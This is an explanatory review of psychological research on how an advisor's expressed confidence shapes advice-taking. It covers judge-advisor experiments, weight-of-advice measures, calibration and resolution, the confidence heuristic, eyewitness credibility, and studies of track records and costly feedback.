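# Advisor Confidence as a Cue in Advice-Taking, from Human Advisors to AI Confidence Scores

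## How advice-taking and confidence are measured

Research on advice-taking studies how people combine someone else's opinion with their own. Psychologists began to study it systematically in the 1990s and have long been interested in the advisor's expressed confidence, which is how sure the advisor says or shows they are, whatever they privately believe. People can seldom check advice on the spot, so they often assume that a more confident advisor knows more and is more often right. Researchers call this shortcut the confidence heuristic. Many AI systems now show a probability next to their output, which raises the question of whether people respond to that number as they would to a person's confidence.

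Suppose a car won't start and its owner asks for advice. One mechanic blames the alternator and says he is 95% sure. A second mechanic also blames the alternator but says he is maybe 30% sure. A diagnostic program gives the same diagnosis with 87% confidence. The advice is the same each time, but most owners would act on it differently, perhaps replacing the part at once in the first case and paying for more tests in the second. Whether they'd be right to do so depends on information beyond these numbers, such as how often the first mechanic has been right when he claimed to be 95% sure, or whether the second is timid or just honest about a hard fault.

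### The judge-advisor experiment

The standard way to measure how much advice influences people goes back to Sniezek and Buckley's *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995). One person, the judge, makes an estimate, receives advice, and then gives a final estimate.

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, ran a typical version of this procedure. Thirty undergraduates answered fifteen questions about the dates of historical events. They then saw each question again, with their own first answer beside that of an advisor identified only by a letter, and typed a final estimate. The computer had drawn the advisor's answer at random from fifty that other people had given earlier. The students did not learn the correct dates during the experiment. Each final estimate with better than average accuracy earned one shekel, so they had a reason to use the advice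 well.

In Yaniv's sample question, about the year the Suez Canal opened, the judge answers 1905 and advisor K answers 1830. The canal opened in 1869, so the judge is 36 years too late and the advisor 39 years too early, but the average of their answers is off by only a year and a half. Errors rarely cancel this well, but they partly cancel when two people make them independently, which is the statistical case for taking advice.

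Researchers express how far the judge moved as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A judge who first estimates 150, receives advice of 170 and settles on 160 has moved 10 of the 20 units toward the advice, which gives a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0 if the judge keeps the first estimate and 1 if the judge adopts the advice.

The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero. Wang and Du (2018), in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, asked people to estimate the number of coins in a glass, and lost between 0.67% and 4.64% of their observations this way across three studies. When the advice is close to the first estimate, small changes can produce extreme weights. A judge who says 150, hears 152 and ends on 155 gets a weight of 2.5. Wang and Du, like many others, reset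 weights below 0 to 0 and weights above 1 to 1. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) goes further and drops rounds where the gap between the advice and the first estimate is under five units before averaging. Its pooled estimate fits one weight to all rounds at once instead of computing a ratio for each. This in effect counts each round in proportion to the square of its gap, so a round with a gap of 20 counts a hundred times as much as a round with a gap of 2.

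A weight of zero is also ambiguous, because people can keep their first answer and still use the advice. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, had students estimate flight distances between European capitals and gave them advice that differed from their first answer by 5% to 75%. When the advice was closest, students kept their first answer about 80% of the time, yet this was also when their confidence in it rose most. They had used the advice as confirmation.

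The mean weight on advice can hide how judges use it. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, ran the procedure with a machine as the advisor. They note that a mean weight of 0.3 could come from a judge who ignores the advice on 70% of trials and adopts it completely on the other 30%. Earlier experiments had found peaks in the distribution of weights at 0, 0.5 and 1. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, therefore modeled the process in two steps. The judge first declines, adopts or compromises, and then, if compromising, decides how far to move. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, fitted a model of this kind to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, although declining was more common in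 some studies, and full adoption was fairly rare. A more confident advisor could raise the mean weight either by leading a few more judges to adopt the advice completely or by moving every judge slightly further toward it.

### Egocentric discounting

Yaniv's judges and advisors came from the same population and were about equally accurate, with average errors of 56 and 50 years. When two people are equally accurate and err independently, the best policy is to average their estimates, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. The judges' mean weight was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 were below 0.5. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call this egocentric discounting, or giving one's own opinion more weight than equally good advice. It is among the most reliable findings in the field. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in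 decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 people. Judges moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the advisor's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice.

Discounting advice hurts accuracy less than one might expect. Using the true dates, Yaniv calculated that the best average weight on advice would have been 0.44, which was 0.17 more than the judges gave it. The modest shifts the judges did make cut their average error from 56 years to 45. Adding the missing 0.17 on every trial would have cut the final errors by only another 3% to 6%, a difference too small to be statistically reliable.

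A weight of one half is also the wrong target when judge and advisor differ in skill. If the judge's squared errors are three times as large as the advisor's, the best weight on the advice is 0.75, so a judge who averages the two estimates gives the advice too little weight. *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter, makes this point about experiments with expert advisors. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, from the same thesis, adds that people bring habits to the laboratory from everyday life, where trusting too readily can harm them.

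Researchers still disagree about why people discount advice. Yaniv proposes that judges know their own reasons but can't see the advisor's. If he is right, an advisor's stated confidence should matter a good deal, since it stands in for those reasons. But *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* tested this account against the idea that people think themselves better than others, and found that neither adequately explains the effect. Wang and Du attribute discounting to the judge's confidence in the first estimate combined with a lack of trust in the advice. In their first study, these two factors accounted for about half of the variation between people in the weight they gave advice.

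### What makes an advisor's confidence good

Accuracy is the share of an advisor's answers that are right, regardless of stated confidence. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. If an advisor is perfectly calibrated, advice given at 80% confidence is right 80% of the time. Resolution is how well an advisor's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. Overconfidence is stated confidence that is higher than the advisor's accuracy warrants.

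| | Ruth | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 7, all at 70% confidence | 7, all at 95% confidence |
| Wrong answers | 3, all at 70% confidence | 3, all at 85% confidence |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Average confidence | 70% | 92% |
| Overconfidence | none | 22 points |
| Calibration | exact | poor |
| Resolution | none | perfect |

Ten answers are too few to judge an advisor by, but if the same pattern held over hundreds, someone meeting both advisors for the first time would be safer with Ruth. She is well calibrated, so she is right about 70% of the time when she says 70%. Paul is usually wrong when he says 85%. But a judge who had seen Paul's record could use his good resolution to do much better with him than with Ruth, by following him when he says 95% and picking the other answer when he says 85%.

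Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, distinguish three kinds of overconfidence: overestimating one's own performance, wrongly believing oneself better than others, and being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate. The first and third are equivalent when a person states a probability for each answer separately, as Ruth, Paul and most advisors in this research do. These probabilities don't measure the second kind, so Paul's percentages don't show whether he thinks he is better than Ruth.

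Several papers in this field use the word "calibration" for resolution. *AI Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Consumer Decision-Making* describes well-calibrated people as those who tend to be confident when they are correct and unsure when they are likely to be wrong. By that description Paul is well calibrated and Ruth is not, the reverse of what the table shows. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* has a section on "confidence-accuracy calibration" whose main statistic, meta-d′, measures resolution, meaning how well people's confidence tracks which of their own answers are right. Other papers give the two different names. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, for example, calls resolution "metacognitive sensitivity" and equates calibration with "metacognitive bias." A paper that reports good calibration may therefore have measured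 something else, and the only way to tell is to look at what it computed.

### How much a stated 90% is worth

Probability theory gives a benchmark for how much a judge should revise their opinion after receiving advice. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. The judge is 60% sure of A, so the odds on B are 40 to 60. An advisor, working independently, chooses B with 90% confidence.

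If that 90% is calibrated, the advisor is right nine times for every time they are wrong, so the advice multiplies the odds on B by nine. Odds of 40 to 60 become 6 to 1, which makes B about 86% likely, and the judge should switch to B with some conviction. If the advisor's claims of 90% have come true only 65% of the time, the same advice multiplies the odds by 65/35, or about 1.9. B is then about 55% likely, and the judge should be close to undecided. If such claims have come true 60% of the time, the advice cancels the judge's own view and leaves B at 50%. The right weight therefore depends on how often the advisor's past claims at that confidence were correct, and the same goes for a program's 87%, however the program arrives at it.

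The same rule can assign weights to a whole panel of advisors. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) weights each expert by the natural logarithm of their odds of being right. An expert who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, one who is right 65% of the time gets 0.62, and the judge in the example, at 60%, gets 0.41. An advisor who reports 90% confidence should get more than five times the judge's weight if that figure is accurate, but about one and a half times if such advice has been right only 65% of the time.

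The arithmetic assumes that the advisor is equally reliable whichever answer is true, and that the two people reached their views separately. If both read the same online post, the advisor's agreement adds little. It also assumes that somebody knows the advisor's hit rate, but a judge who never learns the right answers has to guess it. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) examines one way to guess, based on how often the advisor agrees with the judge. If their decisions are independent, agreement rises in a straight line with the advisor's accuracy, but the slope depends on the judge's own accuracy. A judge who is right 60% of the time will agree with a 90% advisor on 58% of questions and with a 65% advisor on 53%, a gap few people would notice. Judges can do better by giving more weight to agreement on questions where they feel sure, since they are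 most likely to be right on those.

### Observed and assigned confidence

A study that lets real advisors state whatever confidence they feel can't show that confidence itself persuades judges, even if judges follow the confident advisors more. Advisors who feel sure may be right more often, and right answers are easier to accept however the advisor expresses them. Yaniv's third study provides evidence of this. He generated advice by adding or subtracting a fixed number of years from each judge's first estimate, so that half of the advice pointed toward the true date and half away from it. Judges didn't know which was which, and no advisor expressed any confidence, but they still gave more weight to the helpful half. Yaniv's guess is that their own memories gave it some support. If confident advisors were also more accurate, their advice would get the same benefit, and researchers who only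 observed them would attribute it to their confidence.

Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning the confidence themselves. For example, every judge whose initial estimate is 150 sees the advice 170, labelled at random as either "95% sure" or "30% sure." The two groups otherwise differ only by chance, so the difference in their average weight of advice measures the effect of the stated confidence. In *Determining the relative importance of antecedents to advice utilization during decision-making*, Bonaccio similarly manipulated an advisor's confidence, expertise and intentions, and the presence of other advisors, to find out which mattered most.

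This kind of control can remove useful information, as Yaniv's own experiments illustrate for the advice itself. In his second study, the advice came from answers that other people had given, and it cut the judges' average error by about 20%. In the third study, the advice was computed from the judge's own estimate, so it contained no outside knowledge and barely changed the average error, from 65.6 years to 63.4. Confidence assigned by coin toss is uninformative in the same way. An experiment that uses it can show that people follow a confident advisor, but not that they are wrong to, since confidence and accuracy may go together outside the laboratory. To find out whether they are wrong, researchers need advisors who state their own confidence and a record of how often those advisors were right.

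## Confident advisors are followed more, 1995 to 2005

In the first judge-advisor experiments, advisors reported how confident they felt, rather than expressing a level of confidence the researchers had assigned. Sniezek and Buckley found in 1995 that judges followed the more confident advisors. Sniezek and Van Swol found the same in 2001, in experiments that also examined how much judges trusted their advisors.

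In 2005 Van Swol and Sniezek compared confidence with four other factors that might lead a judge to accept an expert's advice: the judge's trust in the advisor, the advisor's accuracy, any prior relationship between the two, and the judge's power to set the advisor's pay. They counted advice as used when the judge's answer matched it. Judges matched the advice more often when they trusted the advisor and when the advisor was confident. With all five factors in a stepwise regression, only confidence significantly predicted matching.

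A stepwise regression adds predictors one at a time, usually strongest first, and keeps a new one only if it improves the prediction. Trust dropped out because it added little once confidence was included. Judges probably trusted confident advisors more, so the two predictors overlapped. When predictors overlap, the procedure keeps whichever is slightly stronger in that sample, and a different sample might favor the other, so this result is weak evidence that trust doesn't matter.

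Advisor accuracy also failed to predict matching. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* gives a different account, in which judges in both of Sniezek and Van Swol's studies learned the right answers during the studies and relied more on accurate advisors. The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully, but accuracy does take time to notice, while a judge can hear how confident an advisor is from the first question. If one advisor is right 80% of the time and another 65% of the time, the weaker advisor will do at least as well as the stronger one over ten questions about three times in ten.

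Matching is also a flawed measure of influence, because confidence would predict it to some extent even if confidence persuaded nobody. On an easy question, the advisor is likely to feel sure and the judge is likely to know the answer already, so their answers will match even if the judge ignored the advice. On a hard question, the advisor is less sure and the two are more likely to differ.

### Why people prefer a narrow estimate

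An advisor can also show confidence by being precise. Someone who says a drive will take four to five hours sounds more confident than someone who says three to six. The wider answer is more likely to be right but less useful for planning. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked participants in three studies to rank estimates that differed in this way.

In one question from *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997), participants compared two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, 140 to 150 and 50 to 300. They also learned that the correct number was 159, which only the wide range contained, but 90% still preferred the narrow range.

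To explain this, Yaniv and Foster propose that people trade accuracy against informativeness. They measure inaccuracy by taking the distance from the true answer to the middle of the range and dividing it by the width of the range:

normalized error = |true answer − midpoint| / width

The range 140 to 150 has its midpoint at 145, which is 14 away from the true value of 159, and a width of 10, so its normalized error is 1.4. The range 50 to 300 has its midpoint at 175, which is 16 away, and a width of 250, so its normalized error is about 0.06. The wide range is better on this measure, but in the model people also penalize an estimate for being wide, and they add the two penalties together. In the simplest version, a participant prefers the narrow range if the extra penalty for a range 25 times as wide is greater than the difference in normalized error, about 1.3.

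The choice on this question also has a simpler explanation. The midpoint of the narrow range is slightly closer to 159 than the midpoint of the wide one, so a participant who compared only the midpoints would also choose the narrow range. The result shows that people will accept a precise estimate that just misses the answer, but by itself it can't show how much they value precision.

The same model implies that a listener who learns the right answer may judge a falsely precise advisor more harshly than one who gave a wider range. If the answer is 159, the estimates 120 to 140 and 130 to 132 miss by similar amounts, but the normalized error is about 1.5 for the wider range and 14 for the narrower one. Yaniv and Foster point out that advisors usually get credit for an informative answer at once, while any penalty for a wrong one comes only when the listener learns the truth. This gives advisors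 a reason to be more precise than they should be.

In their 1997 paper, they examined how precise people are when they make estimates themselves. They gave the same 42 general-knowledge questions to three groups of 43 or 44 people. One group chose how precise to be, as if a friend had asked them in casual conversation, and their ranges contained the right answer 55% of the time. A second group was asked for ranges they were 95% sure contained the answer, but only 43% of the ranges did. A third group gave a best guess with a margin of error, and their ranges contained the answer 45% of the time. Asking people to be 95% sure did not make their ranges significantly wider.

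Nobody in the 95% group was well calibrated. The median participant would have needed ranges 17 times as wide to include the answer 95% of the time. For someone who put the height of Mount Everest at 25,000 to 30,000 feet, that would mean a range from 15,000 feet below sea level to 70,000 feet above it, which is too wide to be useful as advice.

But people were still usually closer to the truth when they gave narrower ranges. For the average participant, the correlation between the width of a range and the size of the error was between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the group. Although the answer often fell outside a narrow range, it made sense in these studies to prefer the more precise estimates, because people were precise about the things they knew best.

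### Confident eyewitnesses

Jurors face a similar problem with eyewitnesses, since they can't check a witness's memory and have to judge it partly by how sure the witness seems. In experiments with simulated trials, mock jurors believe a confident eyewitness more than a hesitant one.

Many people think jurors are right to rely on a witness's confidence. *Eyewitness Accuracy and Confidence* (Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth, 1989) cites surveys in which 56% of jurors, 73% of police officers and 75% of prosecutors, but only 40% of defense attorneys, believed that more confident witnesses are more accurate. The US Supreme Court also named the witness's confidence as a factor in assessing an identification, in *Neil v. Biggers* (1972).

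Smith and her colleagues tested whether this trust in confidence is justified. They showed 96 Stanford undergraduates slides of a car hitting a pedestrian. After a 20-minute break, the students answered a series of two-choice questions about the slides and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 10. They were right 63% of the time. The researchers then examined whether confident students were more accurate than hesitant ones, and whether each student was more accurate on the answers they felt surer of.

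Students' confidence was only weakly correlated with their accuracy, both between students (0.14) and between one student's answers (0.17). It accounted for 2% to 3% of the variation in accuracy. Students were also more confident in answers they gave quickly, although quick answers were hardly more accurate. A juror would therefore have had little reason to prefer the more confident of two such witnesses.

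The study may have understated the link between confidence and accuracy for two reasons. A student who was guessing still had an even chance of being right, which lowers the correlation, and the link is stronger for other kinds of memory. Smith and colleagues cite within-person correlations of 0.48 in a study of text recall and 0.31 in a study of face recognition. They also cite Smith's own data on general-knowledge questions, where people's predictions of whether they would recognize the right answer correlated 0.55 with whether they did. Many judge-advisor experiments use general-knowledge questions, so their judges may have better reason to trust a confident advisor than jurors have to trust a confident witness.

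### Two advisors with the same record

To test whether people prefer confidence even when it carries no extra information, researchers needed advisors who differed in confidence but not in accuracy. They also needed to know what people look for in a forecaster. Yates and colleagues (1996) studied how people who receive probability forecasts judge them, as opposed to the formal rules statisticians use. These people cared whether a forecast was on the correct side of 50%, paid special attention to how extreme it was, and wanted a good explanation for it. The researchers proposed that people prefer forecasters who give extreme probabilities.

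In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) tested this proposal in three experiments. College students evaluated two fictional financial advisors who had each judged how likely various stocks were to rise. One advisor's judgments were moderate and reasonably well calibrated, while the other's were extreme and overconfident. The students tended to prefer the extreme advisor in all three experiments.

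Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), an early account of the work, reports that the advisors assessed 24 stocks and predicted the same number correctly. Most students thought the overconfident advisor knew more, and two thirds would rather have hired that advisor. Indifferent students would have split about evenly, so the preference was clear but far from universal.

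An example shows what the students were giving up. Suppose both advisors make the same predictions about which of 24 stocks will rise, and 18 of the predictions are right. The moderate advisor is 75% sure of every call, and the extreme advisor is 95% sure. A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The moderate advisor scores 0.19 and the extreme advisor scores 0.23. Someone who knew nothing about stocks and said 50% every time would score 0.25, so the extreme advisor does only slightly better than that, despite being right as often as the moderate one.

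The example also shows a limit of the design. If two advisors are right equally often and one is well calibrated, the other can be more confident on average only by being overconfident. Price and Stone's students therefore couldn't choose the more confident advisor without also choosing the overconfident one. They may have liked the extreme advisor's certainty without noticing how poorly it matched the results, or they may have noticed and not cared.

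### How the confidence heuristic works

Price and Stone built a quantitative model of these choices around what they called the confidence heuristic. It works as follows:

1. A person compares the two advisors' probabilities and sees that one advisor's are further from 50%. For a stock, 5% and 95% are equally confident, since one amounts to a firm prediction that the stock won't rise and the other to a firm prediction that it will.
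2. The person takes the more extreme probabilities as a sign that this advisor knows more about stocks.
3. The person also assumes that this advisor has made more correct calls, where a call is correct if it puts the stock on the right side of 50%.
4. The person prefers the advisor who seems to know more and to have been right more often.

In the second and third experiments, the advisors' confidence affected how knowledgeable they seemed. In the third, it also affected how many correct calls students thought each advisor had made. Both beliefs were related to which advisor the students preferred, but the evidence that they influenced this preference is weaker, because Price and Stone didn't assign the beliefs. A student who liked the extreme advisor for another reason, such as a decisive manner, might then have judged that advisor more knowledgeable.

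Later experiments could test the model by telling people that both advisors were right equally often. If people prefer the extreme advisor partly because they overestimate the number of correct calls, this information should weaken the preference. It should not remove it completely, because people could still think the more confident advisor knows more. Whether judges change their minds when they learn about an advisor's errors became a central question after 2007.

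The third experiment suggested that the preference for the extreme advisor was stronger among students high in need for cognition (a liking for effortful thinking) and among those high in right-wing authoritarianism (a measure of deference to established authority). The link with need for cognition is surprising if the heuristic is just a lazy shortcut. In contrast, Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones, except where a high degree of certainty was possible. The findings may differ because enjoying hard thinking is a different trait from stopping to question a first impression. A reflective person might be more likely to ask how anyone could be 95% sure about a stock than someone who merely enjoys thinking.

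### When following confidence is sensible

The heuristic misled Price and Stone's students because the two advisors were equally accurate, but it can be reasonable in other settings. Yaniv and Foster's participants were closer to the truth when they gave narrower ranges, so a listener with years of experience among people like them would have learned to trust precision.

This defense works better for the heuristic's inference that the extreme advisor knows more than for its inference that the extreme advisor made more correct calls. People can't see how much an advisor knows, so they have to infer it from something, but the number of correct calls is on record. A person who credits the extreme advisor with more of them is wrong about that number. An investor who made this mistake with real advisors would keep hiring the overconfident one and would have trouble learning from the results.

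Following confident advisors also makes more sense in some settings than in others. Confidence was a useful sign of accuracy in the studies of general knowledge but nearly useless in Smith and colleagues' study of eyewitnesses.

Price and Stone had students compare two advisors and say which they preferred. Unlike participants in the judge-advisor experiments, the students did not make their own estimates and then revise them, so the results don't give a weight of advice. A person might prefer to hire the more confident advisor and still give that advisor's next estimate no more weight. Comparing two advisors also makes their difference in confidence obvious, while someone who meets only one may not notice that 95% is unusually high.

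Judges may also treat an advisor's confidence as information about the question. If an expert hesitates over a question that looked simple, the judge may doubt that it is simple, as well as doubting the expert. Woo (2025), in *The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking*, found signs of this in three experiments. When the evidence was clear but the advisor sounded unsure, people often became less confident in their own answer even though the advisor agreed with it. This happened most consistently when the advisor was an expert and the person had been much more confident than the advisor. Van Swol and Sniezek (2005) compared five factors that all concerned the advisor or the advisor's relationship with the judge, so their results don't show how much of the effect of confidence came from judges treating it as information about the question.

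Gideon Keren and Karl Halvor Teigen suggested another possible explanation in 2001. People may like extreme forecasts because they are easier to tell apart. An investor who hears 95% for one stock and 5% for another knows at once which to buy. With 60% and 40%, the choice is the same but feels less certain. People could have this preference without believing anything about the advisor's knowledge or past success. The preference would also rest partly on an illusion, because an advisor can turn every 60% into 95% and every 40% into 5% without learning anything new about the stocks or improving the forecasts' resolution.

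## What a known track record changes, 2007 to 2013

Price and Stone's students could see how the financial advisors' predictions turned out and still tended to prefer the overconfident advisor. But both advisors had made the same mistakes, so the results gave students no obvious reason to choose one over the other. In 2007 psychologists began to test what happens when a confident person makes a clear mistake.

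### An error costs a confident witness more

The first tests used fictional courtroom testimony. In Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, 48 students read one of four versions of a trial transcript about a campus break-in. The key witness either said he was absolutely certain or admitted that he wasn't. In half of the versions, he also got a fact wrong, saying the thief left the room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said the thief did.

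*Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes an experiment in which students found a confident witness more credible than an unsure one if he made no error, but less credible if he did. Students were as likely to return a guilty verdict after hearing the unsure witness who made an error as after hearing the confident witness who made none. With about a dozen students per version, though, the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference between those two groups.

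The second experiment gave 103 people conflicting accounts of a car accident from two witnesses. Both witnesses were sure how the accident happened and which car was to blame. They also described the weather and what they had done earlier that day. One was sure of these details too, while the other was only moderately sure what they had done earlier. At first, people found the witness who was sure of everything more credible. Since both were equally sure about the accident, the preference must have come from confidence about a side detail.

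The participants then learned that both witnesses had been right about the weather and wrong about what they had done earlier in the day. The fully confident witness lost more credibility. Jarrett reports that participants now found the less confident witness more credible, while Lebensfeld (2022), in *Do Evaluators of Eyewitness Evidence Believe Highly Confident Eyewitnesses are Poorly Calibrated*, reports that the two ended up about equally credible. In both accounts, an error unrelated to the accident removed the confident witness's advantage.

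This penalty makes sense even if a juror has nothing against confident people. Suppose a juror thinks there is an 80% chance that a witness is careful and a 20% chance that the witness is careless. Statements that a careful witness calls certain are right 98% of the time, compared with 60% for a careless witness. Before any error, the juror should expect a statement the witness calls certain to be right about 90% of the time. If one turns out to be wrong, the chance that the witness is careful falls to 17%, because careless witnesses make such errors 20 times as often. The juror should then expect the witness's other certain statements to be right only 66% of the time. Careful people also make mistakes about details they are unsure of, so if the witness had been unsure of the mistaken detail, the juror would have little reason to doubt the statements the witness was certain about.

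The 2007 results could also mean that people simply prefer the more modest speaker once both have made a mistake. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don’t)*, tested this by adding versions in which the less confident witness was wrong about the detail they were sure of and right about the detail they were unsure of. They concluded that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom people believed, and that credibility depended on whether a witness's confidence had matched the facts.

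Their second experiment showed that a confident witness can regain credibility after a mistake if the mistake was understandable. Both witnesses identified the wrong person as a passenger in one of the cars, but only one was confident, and that witness lost credibility as before. Participants then learned that the passenger had an identical twin who was friends with the driver, and the confident witness's credibility returned to its earlier level. Participants therefore did not always hold a confident mistake against the speaker, but considered whether the confidence had been reasonable at the time.

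### The presumption of calibration

MacCoun and colleagues explained these results with the presumption of calibration, the hypothesis that people who know nothing about a speaker's record assume the speaker's confidence is justified, and so believe confident speakers more. Once they have evidence of how well the speaker's confidence has matched the facts, they use that evidence instead. In her 2011 dissertation, *The Social Consequences of Self Knowledge*, Tenney extended the idea to job interviews. She found that observers valued applicants who knew what they did and did not know, and that this was not just because observers liked modesty.

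By calibration, these researchers mean being confident when right and unconfident when wrong, which is closer to resolution.

When advisors have no track record, the confidence heuristic and the presumption of calibration both predict that people will follow the more confident one. The heuristic is quick and effortless, and people may use it even when they can see the advisor's results, whereas the presumption is a default belief that people give up when the results contradict it. A study in which participants never learn the right answers therefore can't distinguish the two accounts.

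Giving up the default of trusting the more confident person seems to take effort. In an experiment from *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults and children aged five and six heard about an accident from two witnesses, each of whom was right once and wrong once. As *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* describes the design, one witness was confident both times, while the other was confident when right and unsure when wrong. Both then testified again, confidently. Adults believed the witness whose earlier confidence had matched their accuracy, but adults who were doing a second task at the same time believed the witness who was always confident, as did the children. Young children may be capable of more than this suggests. *Children’s understanding of when a person’s confidence and hesitancy is a cue*, a set of three experiments with 662 children aged three to twelve, found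 evidence that they use a person's history of calibration when deciding whom to learn from.

The result for busy adults partly fits both accounts. People can override their trust in confidence, as the presumption of calibration predicts, but when distracted they behave as the heuristic predicts.

### Guessing weights from photographs

The witness studies asked people what they thought of a speaker. They did not measure how far people revised their own estimates, and nobody gained or lost by trusting the wrong witness. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) added both the measure and the stakes. In its first study, 184 people, mostly students, estimated the weights of ten strangers from photographs of their heads and shoulders. Each participant divided 100% across fourteen ten-pound bands between 90 and 230 pounds, and could put it all on one band if certain.

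An advisor then named one band and gave a confidence level, such as 65%. Participants knew the advisor had seen a full-body picture, and they could revise their estimates before learning the person's real weight. The more probability they had placed on the correct band, the more tickets they earned in a draw for $100 prizes.

An advisor who estimates a person's weight by choosing among weight bands can pick the right one while being only 30% sure of it. If the question is instead whether a 152-pound person weighs more than 150 pounds, an advisor who says "51% likely" only barely favors the right answer.

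Sah and colleagues randomly assigned each participant one of four fictional advisors. Confident advisors stated confidence between 85% and 100%, averaging 95%, and hesitant ones between 25% and 35%, averaging 30%. For the first five photographs, the advisor was either right every time or wrong every time, by two to four bands. For the last five, every advisor gave the right band without stating any confidence, and participants received no feedback, so that the researchers could see whether the advisor's earlier performance still affected people. At the end, participants rated their advisor on six qualities, including competence, trustworthiness and reliability, and the researchers averaged the ratings into one credibility score.

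| Advisor | Average stated confidence | Right answers in the first five | Credibility | Chance of this record if the stated confidence were accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 95% | 5 | 4.00 | 77% |
| Hesitant and right | 30% | 5 | 3.67 | about 1 in 400 |
| Hesitant and wrong | 30% | 0 | 2.84 | 17% |
| Confident and wrong | 95% | 0 | 2.23 | about 1 in 3 million |

The last column is calculated from the average confidence levels, assuming that the advisor's answers are independent. It shows how strongly each record contradicts the advisor's stated confidence. A well-calibrated advisor could easily miss five in a row at 30% confidence, but this is practically impossible at 95%.

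As in the witness studies, confidence helped an advisor who was right and hurt one who was wrong, and people rated the confident advisor who was always wrong lowest. However, accuracy mattered much more than the match between confidence and accuracy. The hesitant advisor who was always right was badly calibrated, since he stated only 30% confidence, but people rated him well above the hesitant advisor who was always wrong.

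Participants had good reason to follow the hesitant but accurate advisor, since he knew more than he claimed. Sah and colleagues suggest that participants marked him down slightly because they attributed some of his success to luck. But an advisor with a 30% chance of being right each time would get all five right only about once in 400 attempts, so participants would have done better to conclude that he was too modest.

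Participants gave more weight to advice from accurate advisors, averaging .84, than to advice from inaccurate ones, averaging .54. Confidence made no statistically reliable difference, with averages of .67 for confident advisors and .71 for hesitant ones, and there was no sign that its effect differed between accurate and inaccurate advisors. The same was true for the first five photographs alone, when participants could see the advisor's confidence each time.

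These weights are high for the field, probably because the advisor had seen a better picture. Sah and colleagues' formula also differs slightly from the usual one because it ignores whether the participant moved toward the advice or away from it. Someone who first says 167 pounds, receives advice centered on 195 and settles on 181 gets a weight of .5. Someone who distrusts the advisor and moves the same distance the other way, to 153, also gets .5. This could make the inaccurate advisors look more influential than they were.

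### When feedback is missing or costs something

People often can't see an advisor's record so easily. In their second study, Sah and colleagues gave 377 people the same task with five photographs and varied what they could learn about the advisor. After each final estimate, one group learned for free whether the advisor was correct and, if not, by how many bands the advisor had missed. Another group received no feedback. A third group could buy feedback on the next photograph for one lottery ticket, when a perfect estimate earned only two.

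With free feedback, the results largely repeated those of the first study. Participants gave accurate advisors a weight of .82 and inaccurate ones .53, and confidence had no reliable effect. They again gave the lowest credibility rating, 2.39, to the confident advisor who was always wrong. This time they rated confident and hesitant accurate advisors about the same (4.41 and 4.27).

Without feedback, participants relied on the advisors' confidence. They gave confident advisors a weight of .93 and hesitant ones .60. Advisors who were always wrong influenced them about as much as those who were always right, with weights of .79 and .77, because participants had no way to tell the two apart. Adopting the advice almost entirely would have been sensible if the stated 95% confidence had been accurate.

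The participants who could buy feedback bought it only 22% of the time, and 44% of them bought it at least once. They gave confident advisors a weight of .77 and hesitant ones .54, with no reliable difference between accurate and inaccurate advisors. Buyers and non-buyers behaved differently:

| | Weight given to confident advisors | Weight given to hesitant advisors |
|---|---|---|
| Bought feedback | .67 | .68 |
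| Did not buy feedback | .83 | .42 |

Participants chose whether to buy feedback, and those who bought it might already have been less influenced by an advisor's confidence. The table therefore can't show that buying feedback reduced that influence.

The researchers assigned the advisors' confidence at random to measure its effect on checking. Participants with a confident advisor bought feedback an average of 0.63 times out of five, compared with 1.58 times for those with a hesitant advisor. About 35% of participants with a confident advisor bought it at least once, compared with 53% of the others. The advisor's accuracy made no difference.

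Buying little feedback was partly reasonable. Feedback arrived after the final estimate, so it could improve only later estimates, and on the fifth photograph it could improve none. Someone who takes a 95% claim at face value also expects to hear that the advisor was correct, and may see no point in paying for that. But they would need the feedback to learn whether the claim was accurate. Participants also gave confident advice more weight, so they had more to lose from an error they never discovered. Having to pay for feedback therefore helped confident advisors, because participants were less likely to find out whether the advice deserved that weight.

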